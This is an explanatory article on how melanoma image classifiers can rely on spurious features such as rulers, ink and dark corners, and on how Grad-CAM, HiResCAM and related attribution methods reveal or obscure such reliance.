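# Using Grad-CAM and SHAP to compare melanoma classifiers: why accurate models can rely on irrelevant image features

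## What is a melanoma classifier, and how can it be right for the wrong reason?

A melanoma classifier is a computer program that estimates from a photograph how likely a skin lesion is to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most are neural networks. Engineers supply thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, rather than a list of symptoms, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the diagnoses. Some of these classifiers do about as well as dermatologists in tests. But a network can reach the right answer by relying on something other than the lesion, such as dark corners left by the camera's round lens, if that feature is correlated with the diagnosis in the training photographs.

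Accuracy doesn't measure whether a classifier relies on irrelevant image features, so researchers also make attribution maps, which mark how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output, as calculated by a method such as Grad-CAM or Kernel SHAP. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers to tell melanoma from moles and applied both methods to some of them.

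### What doctors look for

Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment, and it is the skin cancer most likely to kill. Melanocytes also form naevi, which are ordinary harmless moles. An early melanoma can look very much like a naevus. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors must balance the risk of missing an early melanoma against the risk of cutting out too many harmless naevi. A pathologist confirms the diagnosis by examining the removed tissue under a microscope.

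Doctors examining a skin lesion with the naked eye can use the ABCD rule of thumb: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, and a diameter above about 6 millimetres. Dermoscopy, photography of the skin through a lit magnifying lens, also shows structures below the surface. The best known is the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines that tends to be even in a naevus and uneven in a melanoma. Doctors also look for dots, globules, streaks, vessels and white or blue-grey areas. In one meta-analysis that Pham and colleagues cite, the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds that a melanoma is diagnosed as melanoma, divided by the odds that a benign lesion is) was 15.6 times as high with dermoscopy as with the naked eye.

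No single structure is enough to tell whether a lesion is melanoma, though. A review of 22,796 lesions found that finger-like projections at the edge and shiny white structures were highly specific to melanoma, while irregular pigmentation and a blue-white haze appeared in more melanomas but also in more benign lesions. Among melanomas that doctors found while monitoring suspicious lesions over time, 59.2% had not developed the conventional criteria and could be identified only by comparing them side by side with an earlier photograph. So a network's behaviour can't be judged against a short checklist of structures.

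### From pixels to a probability

Melanoma classifiers are usually convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across the image in successive layers. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) describe the steps for medical readers in *Convolutional neural networks*.

A computer stores a grey photograph as a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour photograph as three such grids. A filter is a much smaller grid, typically 3 × 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the nine filter values by the nine pixel values beneath them and adds the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. It gives 3 × (200 − 50) = 450 on a patch with 50s on the left and 200s on the right, and 0 on evenly coloured skin. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges, and the grid of its responses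 across the image is called its feature map.

The network then sets negative responses to zero and shrinks each feature map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The next layer applies new filters to these maps, and the process repeats. Early filters respond to edges and spots, while later ones respond to combinations of them, such as a mesh or a ragged outline.

At the end the network has to turn a stack of feature maps into one answer. A common design averages each of the last maps into a single number $f_k$, then multiplies each number by a learned weight $w_k$ and adds the results to a constant:

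$$z = b + \sum_k w_k f_k$$

The total $z$ is the class score, or logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a fixed formula squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −2 gives 12%.

The classifier can use any part of the image, not only the lesion. Its filters also pass over the corners and surrounding skin, and the averaging step discards the position of each response. A filter that responds to a dark corner therefore contributes to the logit in the same way as one that responds to an uneven pigment network.

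Training doesn't confine it either. The filters and weights start out as poor guesses. For each batch of training images a loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the correct labels, and the procedure moves every weight $w$ a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$w := w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The label "melanoma" is the only guidance in that formula. It carries no hint of where in the picture the melanoma is.

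A CNN has millions of weights and medical datasets are small, so engineers rarely train one from scratch. Instead, they take a network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, and adapt it to skin images. This is called transfer learning, and it works because filters for edges and textures are as useful on skin as on dogs and cars. *Convolutional neural networks* describes one variant that keeps the pretrained filters fixed and trains only a new classifier on top of them. In fine-tuning, training on the new images also changes the filters.

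Lynch (2026) gives a recent example in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*. Lynch, a dermatologist, started with Inception v3, an architecture (a layout of layers) that Google published in 2015, with weights pretrained on everyday photographs. Fine-tuning all its layers on 68,011 skin images took about twenty minutes. The resulting model chose the correct diagnosis from six options for 125 of 200 biopsied lesions (62%). Two of the strongest general-purpose models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were correct for 84 and 85 (about 42%). These were hard cases, since even the benign lesions had seemed suspicious enough to biopsy, and the CNN still identified only 13 of the 30 melanomas.

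### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it correctly identifies as benign. Accuracy is the share of all lesions that it classifies correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

A classifier outputs a probability, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a lesion counts as suspicious. Lowering the cut-off catches more melanomas but also flags more benign lesions. In PROVE-AI, a prospective study that Pham and colleagues discuss, the investigators set the cut-off low to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas (96.8% sensitivity), but it also flagged 318 of the 508 other lesions (37.4% specificity). Its accuracy, the share of all lesions it classified correctly, was 47%. Accuracy means little when melanomas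 are rare, because a program that called every lesion benign would have scored 84% on the same patients while missing every melanoma.

The AUC, which does not require a cut-off, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and two naevi score 0.6 and 0.1. The melanoma scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the AUC does not show which part of the image produced them.

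### How accurate the classifiers are in 2026

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients. All were prospective, meaning that the investigators assessed patients as they came in rather than using archived images. Every AI system was a CNN. AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% (95% confidence interval 63.6% to 94.5%) and a specificity of 75.6%. Dermatologists had 78.6% and 75.2%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

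AI sensitivity varied widely around that average, from 16.4% to 100%, with the lowest figure coming from an algorithm that caught 9 of 55 melanomas. The 80.9% average is an unweighted mean of ten sets of results, four of which come from one study of a single system, DERM, in two versions at two clinics. Without those four, the mean drops to about 69%. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (Diao, Zhu and Tang, 2026) found AI slightly better than doctors on specificity and worse on sensitivity. It is hardly an independent check, because all ten of its studies are also in the other meta-analysis, which adds only the DERM study. Whether AI or dermatologists have the higher sensitivity seems to depend largely on that one study.

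Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues also rate most of the studies at high risk of bias. Nine of the eleven included only lesions that were pigmented, melanocytic or already considered suspicious, which leaves out many of the harmless spots seen in an ordinary clinic. The result therefore suggests that the classifiers do about as well as dermatologists on lesions that a dermatologist has already picked out.

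The gap between older and newer models widens on harder images. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,117 cases that included rare and atypical lesions, and had 652 physicians diagnose samples of 100. They compared a first-generation CNN with two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. PanDerm's initial training used more than 2 million skin images from 11 institutions, according to *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). The older CNN named the correct diagnosis in 56.7% of cases, and the physicians did so in 65.9%. The PanDerm version that used only dermoscopy images reached 72.2%, slightly below the 74.2% reached by experts with more than ten years' experience.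 The version that also used ordinary photographs and patient data did worse, at 66.3%.

The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the dermoscopy-only version had an AUC of 91% on the simpler task of classifying lesions as benign or malignant. Its specificity was 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy of 0.82 implies a sensitivity of about 70%, and the expert dermatologists were still better at detecting cancers.

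Some hospitals already act on such outputs without clinician review. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes an urgent skin cancer pathway with 8,391 patients at two sites, where the software discharged 31% and 25% of cases as benign. False negatives were rare in the available follow-up. But if a classifier in such a pathway misses a melanoma because it relied on an irrelevant image feature, no clinician can catch the error before the patient is discharged.

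### Shortcuts, and an example with dark corners

A spurious cue is an image feature that predicts the diagnosis in a dataset but has no medical bearing on it. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns to rely on a spurious cue. Other names for this include confounding and the "Clever Hans" effect (*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, 2026).

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when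 the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, accuracy can't show whether a network is using shape, location or pixel count.

A CNN would avoid that mistake because its filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, but it can still rely on an irrelevant cue that is itself a pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that performed well at the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

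The same thing can happen with skin images. Suppose a test set holds 100 melanomas and 100 naevi. Dark corners appear in 80 of the melanoma photographs and 20 of the naevus photographs, perhaps because the specialist clinic that supplied most of the melanomas used a different lens. Model A uses only the corners and classifies an image as melanoma if they are dark. It flags 80 of the 100 melanomas and correctly labels 80 of the 100 naevi as benign. Model B uses only the lesion and also has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Both models are right on 160 of the 200 images, and their AUCs are equal.

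Now both models go to a clinic whose device darkens the corners of every photograph, and again examine 100 melanomas and 100 naevi.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (corners), test set | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B (lesion), test set | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model A (corners), new clinic | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model B (lesion), new clinic | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A now classifies every image as melanoma. With a device that never darkens the corners, it would also score 50%, but its errors would be worse for patients because it would classify every melanoma as harmless.

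A real network can use both cues. Suppose Model C gives an image one point for dark corners and one point for a suspicious lesion, and the two cues vary independently within each diagnosis. Its AUC on the test set is about 90%, the highest of the three models, against 80% for either cue alone. Training uses any cue that lowers the loss, so it will tend to favour combining the two. A cautious doctor might flag every image with at least one point. That rule catches 96% of the melanomas in the test set, but it flags every patient in the clinic with dark corners.

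Actual classifiers do lose accuracy when the images change. Pham and colleagues report that the best algorithm in a 2019 contest run by ISIC, a public archive of skin images, fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy on familiar images to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Shortcuts are only one possible explanation for the drop, because the harder set also included diagnoses that were absent from training, which no algorithm could have named.

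Attribution maps might distinguish Model A from Model B using the original 200 photographs, without images from a second clinic. A faithful map would highlight the corners for Model A and the lesion for Model B. Young and colleagues found maps of real classifiers that highlighted dark corners. However, Pham and colleagues caution that such maps can expose reliance on an artifact or the background but cannot prove that a model reached its result for a clinically valid reason. A bright patch over the lesion may come from its pigment network or from a hair lying across it.

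## Which irrelevant features do skin images contain, and why do they predict the diagnosis?

Photographs of skin lesions can also show hair, dark corners and reflections from the camera, and the rulers, ink, gel and patches that doctors add when they prepare the skin. Any of these can become a spurious cue, either because doctors prepare worrying lesions differently from harmless ones, or because clinics with different equipment see different mixes of patients.

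### How artifacts get into the picture

Dark corners (vignetting) appear because the dermatoscope's lens and contact plate block some of the light at the edge of the sensor. The effect ranges from slight shading to a black ring around a circular picture. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that the shape of the ring differs between devices, and therefore between the clinics that contributed the images. A network that recognises the ring has in effect identified the clinic, much as the pneumonia classifier learned to identify hospitals.

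Some skin images contain rulers because doctors place an adhesive strip with a scale beside a lesion to record its size. Attia and Mukherjee note that doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers are associated with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. A classifier that relies on rulers is partly reproducing the doctor's existing suspicion, which doesn't help patients whose doctors measure every lesion or none.

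Surgical ink also reflects the doctor's judgement. Doctors draw on the skin in red, blue, purple, green or black to outline an area of interest or show where to take a biopsy. In a set of 12,563 clinical photographs described in *Global Saliency* (2019), ink appeared in 58% of the melanoma images, 48% of the naevus images and 74% of the images of basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous skin cancer. In that collection, ink is weak evidence for melanoma when the only alternative is a naevus, but evidence against it when the alternative is basal cell carcinoma.

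Coloured patches are adhesive dressings on the skin near the lesion. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labelled patches in the ISIC 2019 collection occur only in naevus (mole) images. This pattern would arise if one contributing clinic used patches and photographed only moles. A network trained on these images could learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless.

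A classifier can use hair as a cue for melanoma because the amount of hair varies with age, sex and body site, which are all related to melanoma risk. Hair can also hide the lesion's border and texture, which the classifier should use.

Doctors often put gel between the skin and the lens to reduce glare, and the gel leaves bubbles and sometimes a visible edge. Like the dark ring, a gel edge can reveal where a picture came from. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) searched by hand for seven types of artifact in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection for teaching dermatologists. They found gel edges and patches in the ISIC images but none in the Atlas.

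Reflections are bright spots where the skin or gel bounces the lamp's light back into the lens. They are correlated with benign keratosis, a group of harmless growths that are often raised and waxy. The lesion itself might therefore partly cause the reflections, which would make them a less clear-cut artifact than a ruler.

Some irrelevant features can't be outlined in the image. Pahde and colleagues give the example of slight shifts in colour or brightness between imaging devices. A reddish tint may come from the lamp, the camera settings or the patient's skin.

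### How common are they, and how closely do they follow the diagnosis?

In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched all 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019 for artifacts. They found dark corners in 9,187 (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%), but gave no count for hair. Reviewers looked for dark corners and ink by eye and drew masks over them. A neural network made the masks for hair and rulers, and annotators corrected them where necessary.

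*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between some of these features and the diagnosis in the same collection. The correlation is 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, 0.22 between red colouring and naevi, and 0.16 between reflections and benign keratosis, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

These correlations look weak, but a rare artifact can have a low correlation and still be a very strong clue when it does appear. Take a collection of 25,000 images with 4,500 melanomas, which is roughly the make-up of ISIC 2019, and suppose that 250 images contain a ruler. A correlation of 0.18 then means that 217 of the 250 rulers lie beside melanomas:

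| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 217 | 4,283 | 4,500 |
| Other diagnosis | 33 | 20,467 | 20,500 |

An image with a ruler has an 87% chance of showing a melanoma, compared with 18% for an image picked at random. The correlation between rulers and melanoma is low because 99% of the images have no ruler. Even if all 250 rulers were beside melanomas, the correlation would be only 0.21.

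A classifier that used only the ruler would have an AUC of about 52% on this collection, barely better than guessing. A network could therefore rely heavily on rulers whenever they appear without much effect on its overall AUC, so this reliance is hard to detect from test scores.

The real correlation is less certain than the one in the example, because Rane and colleagues had labels for only 260 rulers, and Wegley and colleagues found 13 times as many in the same collection. Pahde and colleagues had released those 260 labels, which they took from an earlier project by Anders and colleagues. That project looked for artifacts by grouping images that a network processed in similar ways, so people may not have checked every image for a ruler.

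Pahde and colleagues provide direct evidence that the labels are incomplete. They identified the pattern of network activity that distinguishes images labeled as containing a ruler, then ranked the other images by how strongly they produced that pattern. The top-ranked images they show contain rulers that the earlier annotation had missed. Missed labels probably explain much of the difference between the two counts, though some of it could also come from mistakes by the automatic detector that produced the larger count.

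Complete labels could raise or lower the figure of 0.18. It may be too high if the annotators mainly found rulers beside melanomas, but it is probably too low if they missed rulers evenly across diagnoses. We can't tell which from the larger count, because Wegley and colleagues don't break it down by diagnosis.

Bissoto and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 annotation by inspecting every image by hand. They too found only modest correlations between the seven artifacts and malignancy. They suggest that a network might still benefit by combining many weak cues into a strong one or, more likely in their view, by using differences in equipment or procedure that it can detect but people can't see. If the second explanation is right, removing every visible ruler and ink mark would still leave some irrelevant cues in the images.

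### Networks learn to recognise artifacts

An artifact that predicts the diagnosis matters only if the network can detect it. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle et al. (2018) looked inside a small CNN for signs that it detected such artifacts. They trained it from scratch on 12,838 ISIC images, 928 of which showed malignant lesions. It had an AUC of 0.75 on 600 other images.

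The researchers enlarged each feature map to the size of the photograph and overlaid it in green, darker where the filter had responded more strongly. The last two of the eight convolutional layers were the most informative. Some filters there responded to the lower or left border of the lesion, and others to dark areas inside it, which a dermatologist would also examine. But one filter responded to hair, and others to reflections, gel and rulers. They found no filter that precisely picked out globules, dots or blood vessels.

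This was feature-map visualisation, not Grad-CAM or SHAP. A feature map shows where a filter responds, but not how the rest of the network uses the response. In the simple design described earlier, a filter's contribution to the logit is its average response times a learned weight. Suppose a hair filter has an average response of 4 on a hairy image, and everything else in the image adds up to a logit of 0. With a weight of 0.5, the filter raises the logit to 2 and the probability of melanoma from 50% to 88%. With a weight of 0, the filter doesn't change the probability, but its feature map is the same.

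In Van Molle and colleagues' network, the last feature maps pass through three further layers, which makes the effect of any one map even harder to work out. A hair filter could even be useful, if later layers used it to discount the dark lines of hair across a lesion. The researchers showed that a network trained only to separate malignant from benign lesions can develop a filter that responds to hair. They say they have not shown a causal relation between the features and the output, so their result does not establish that the diagnosis depends on hair.

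Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate detector for each type of artifact to measure how easily networks learn to recognise them. On ISIC images, the AUC was 98.2% for both rulers and patches, 97.8% for ink, 95.6% for dark corners and 94.0% for hair. Gel bubbles were the hardest to detect, at 85.3%. When the researchers covered 90% of each image, the ruler detector still reached 88.1%.

The medical signs seem harder to learn than features such as rulers. In a 2018 ISIC contest to outline structures such as the pigment network and globules, the best entry had an overlap score of only about 0.3 out of 1. Outlining a structure is harder than reporting whether a ruler is present, so this score isn't directly comparable with scores for detecting rulers. A ruler has straight edges, high contrast and much the same shape in every picture, which probably explains why a network finds it easily.

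There is also some evidence that classifiers use these features in the direction the correlations suggest. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined the internal features of a melanoma classifier built on VGG-16, a widely used CNN architecture. Features for red skin and patches counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and those for rulers counted slightly towards melanoma. Showing that a ruler or ink mark changes the output requires an intervention test.

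### Classifying melanomas without seeing them

If cues outside the lesion predict the diagnosis, a network should be able to do better than chance with the lesion hidden. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested this by removing more and more of the image. They used 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses (a common harmless growth), and fine-tuned an Inception v4 network for each stage of removal. Each network's training and test images had the same parts missing, so it could learn from what was left.

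They began with whole images. Next they blacked out every pixel inside the lesion, which removes its colours and structures but keeps its outline. Then they covered the lesion with a black rectangle, which hides the outline but still shows the lesion's approximate size. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, or about 70% of the picture. They argued that this left nothing a doctor could assess with the ABCD rule or any other standard checklist.

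The 2020 paper reports the resulting AUCs and adds another test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images so that every picture had the same background.

| What the researchers hid | AUC on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | AUC on ISIC with the background replaced too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
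| Inside of the lesion | 77.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Lesion and its outline | 77.1% | 71.3% | 67.0% |
| About 70% of the image | 71.1% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

With about 70% of the image covered, the network still had an AUC of 71.1%. Bissoto and colleagues compare this with a benchmark of 67% from 157 German dermatologists, who assessed 100 ISIC images of 80 naevi and 20 melanomas. The comparison is not very fair, because the dermatologists saw different images with a different mix of diagnoses and had not trained on thousands of examples from the same archive. It therefore doesn't show that a network can diagnose melanoma better than a dermatologist when the lesion is hidden.

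The network's AUC of 71.1% is more usefully compared with chance. As a check, the researchers trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 50%. Identical images all get the same score, so every pair of a melanoma and a benign lesion is a tie, and a tie counts as half. The original network's 71.1% therefore could not have come merely from benign lesions being more common, and the network must have used something that differed between the images.

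#### What could the network still see?

One possible clue is the black rectangle itself. The researchers centred it on the lesion, so its position showed where the lesion was. They also kept the rectangle larger than 250 × 250 when that was necessary to cover the lesion, so the largest lesions still had larger rectangles. Melanomas tend to be bigger than benign lesions, so the rectangle's size can help predict the diagnosis.

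The results with the replaced background show roughly how much the rectangle's size and position helped, since almost nothing else differs between those images. The network still had an AUC of 67.0% with the smaller rectangles, the same as the dermatologists' benchmark, and 59.8% with the larger ones. So the rectangle alone could account for about 10 of the 21 points above chance in the original 70% test. The other 11 or so would have to come from the strip of skin around it and any artifacts there. This split is only an estimate, because the contributions to AUC don't simply add.

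Another finding in the 2020 paper supports this reading. The researchers used the features each network had extracted to find which images it treated as most similar. For the networks trained on covered lesions, lesion size and position mattered much more, and large lesions no longer appeared among small ones. Size is a real medical sign, but the researchers point out that no guideline keeps the scale of the photographs comparable. A large rectangle may mean a large lesion or just a closer picture.

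#### Does the result carry over to other images?

A network that has learned quirks of the ISIC archive should do worse on images from elsewhere. To check this, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on all 2,594 ISIC images and tested them on the 872 from the Atlas. With whole images, the AUC fell slightly, from 86.3% on ISIC to 83.5% on the Atlas. With 70% of the image covered, it did not fall (71.1% on ISIC and 71.5% on the Atlas).

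The researchers suggest that both collections may share the same biases. That is plausible for rulers and ink, because doctors in many places measure and mark the lesions that worry them, but it can't explain patches or gel edges, which do not occur in the Atlas. The rectangle again explains part of the result, since the AUC on the Atlas was still 64.1% with the background replaced. A test on a second dataset is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it exposes cues peculiar to one archive but misses those that come from habits doctors share.

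The Atlas also grades its cases by difficulty. On the hardest ones, hiding the lesion made little difference to the results, which suggests that the network had not learned to use the details of those lesions even when they were visible. A second opinion would be most valuable for patients with such lesions.

#### Does an ordinary classifier use these cues?

The experiment shows that information about the diagnosis is available outside the lesion, but not how much an ordinary classifier relies on it, because the networks trained on images without the lesion had to use whatever remained. When the lesion was intact and the whole background was replaced (top row of the table), the AUC was 81.5%, only 4.8 points below the result for whole images. A network can therefore get most of its performance from the lesion alone, although a network given both may still use the background.

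The 2019 paper also tried the opposite approach, giving the network extra medical information as maps of where the pigment network, globules, streaks and two other structures lay. Adding these maps to the images did not improve the AUC. Networks that saw only the maps did worse than those that saw only the skin around a hidden lesion. The maps were fairly crude. They showed where a structure was but not whether it was regular or irregular, which is often what matters for the diagnosis. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a network will rely on medical signs when they are available.

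### Could the surrounding skin contain real medical information?

Bissoto and colleagues considered this unlikely in 2019 because the standard checklists use nothing outside the lesion. But these checklists include only a few signs that doctors have found practical, so the rest of the image may still contain medically useful information.

Features outside the lesion are sometimes relevant to the diagnosis. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) used Grad-CAM on a CNN that distinguished seven types of pigmented lesion. The maps showed more weight outside the lesion for actinic keratosis, a growth caused by years of sun exposure, than for the other diagnoses. The skin around an actinic keratosis always has sun damage, so the background contains a legitimate clue. The researchers suspected that people often miss it because they concentrate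 on the lesion. After they taught medical students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, the students' rate of correct diagnoses for actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

This shows that the background can contain useful medical information, but not that this information explains the results with hidden lesions. Bissoto and colleagues' images included no actinic keratoses, so sun damage could explain their results only if it helped separate melanomas from naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses. It might do so to some extent, because sun exposure also raises the risk of melanoma. By 2020 they had softened their view, writing that the skin around a lesion might provide legitimate context and that this was a reason not to simply discard the background.

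Researchers disagree about whether skin tone is irrelevant. Van Molle and colleagues found filters that responded to pale or pinkish skin, and noted that dermatologists also consider skin type because pale skin burns more easily. Attia and Mukherjee treat the tone of the surrounding skin as a spurious cue with no diagnostic information. Both views are partly right, since pale skin is relevant to a patient's overall risk but is very weak evidence that a particular mole is a melanoma. If a training set contains few melanomas on dark skin, a network may learn to score every lesion on dark skin far lower than the difference in risk justifies.

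An attribution map that highlights the background is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses a shortcut. Someone has to check whether the highlighted area contains a ruler, a dark corner or sun-damaged skin.

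## How does Grad-CAM decide which parts of an image to highlight?

Van Molle and colleagues could not tell from feature maps alone whether a filter that responded to hair affected the diagnosis. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) estimates how much each feature map affects the score for a chosen class, then uses those estimates as weights to combine the maps into one image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its maps still record where those patterns are.

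### From the image to the map

Grad-CAM first runs the image through the network (a forward pass). It stores the last convolutional layer's feature maps and the raw score (logit) for the class of interest, here melanoma.

The software then runs a backward pass to compute the gradient of the melanoma score for every number in every feature map. The gradient is how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly and the rest of the layer stayed the same. With a gradient of 2, raising the number by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.02. Grad-CAM does not use these gradients to change the network, as training would.

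Grad-CAM then averages the gradients across each feature map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,\,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $c$ is the class, $y^c$ is its score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $A_{ij}^k$ is its value in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is positive if stronger responses in the $k$-th map would, on average, raise the score.

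Finally, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The result, $L^c$, is a grid the same size as each feature map. The software enlarges it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. It usually also rescales the map so that the highest value is 1, then lays it over the photograph in colour.

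The rescaling makes a map that peaked at 0.1 look as vivid as one that peaked at 10. The brightest area has the highest value in that image, but it may have had little effect on the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut in a network they had fine-tuned to tell photographs of doctors from those of nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, which came from a search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which supports their interpretation that the original network had relied on gender.

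### How averaging can reverse the sign

A single weight per feature map can be misleading if the same response raises the score in one place and lowers it in another. Take one 2 × 2 feature map and its gradient:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the filter responds to dark patches, and the network has learned to treat them as evidence of melanoma except at the top left, where they are usually caused by the camera lens at a clinic that photographs mostly moles. In this image, the only dark patch is at the top left.

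The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the top left a value of 0.5 × 4 = +2 and highlights it as evidence for melanoma. But the gradient there is −1, so if the score is a weighted sum of the four numbers, the dark patch lowered it by 1 × 4 = 4. The other three positions made the average gradient positive, even though they contributed nothing to the score because the filter did not respond there.

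Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each number by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the numbers at matching positions. In the example, HiResCAM's value at the top left is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the map no longer highlights the dark patch as evidence for melanoma.

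Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the positions that raise the score when the last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer, which takes a weighted sum of all its inputs. Each number in the feature maps then has its own weight, and its gradient equals that weight. Multiplying each number by its gradient and summing the products across the maps at a position gives the amount that position added to the score. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers.

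#### Networks that average their feature maps

The sign can't flip in this way in networks that follow the first section's formula, $z = b + \sum_k w_k f_k$, where $f_k$ is the average of feature map $k$ (a step called global average pooling). Raising the response at any one of the map's $Z$ positions by 1 changes the score by $w_k / Z$. All the gradients within a map are therefore equal, so averaging them loses no information.

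Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce the same map. Before ReLU, the map's values add up to $z - b$, so the map divides the whole score, except the constant $b$, among the positions. ResNet, DenseNet and Inception v3 normally have this design, but VGG-16 passes its feature maps to several fully connected layers, which can weight each position differently.

Young and colleagues added a pooling layer and a dense (fully connected) layer to Inception but did not specify the kind of pooling. If they used global average pooling, the usual choice, this error could not have affected their maps.

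An extra dense layer can cause a different problem. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, note that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which may differ from a feature's actual contribution. Suppose a network adds the average response of a ruler filter to the score, but caps it at 2. If the response is 5, the ruler adds 2 to the score. A slightly stronger or weaker response would still add 2, so the gradient is 0 and the ruler is missing from both the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps.

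### Does the averaging error matter in trained networks?

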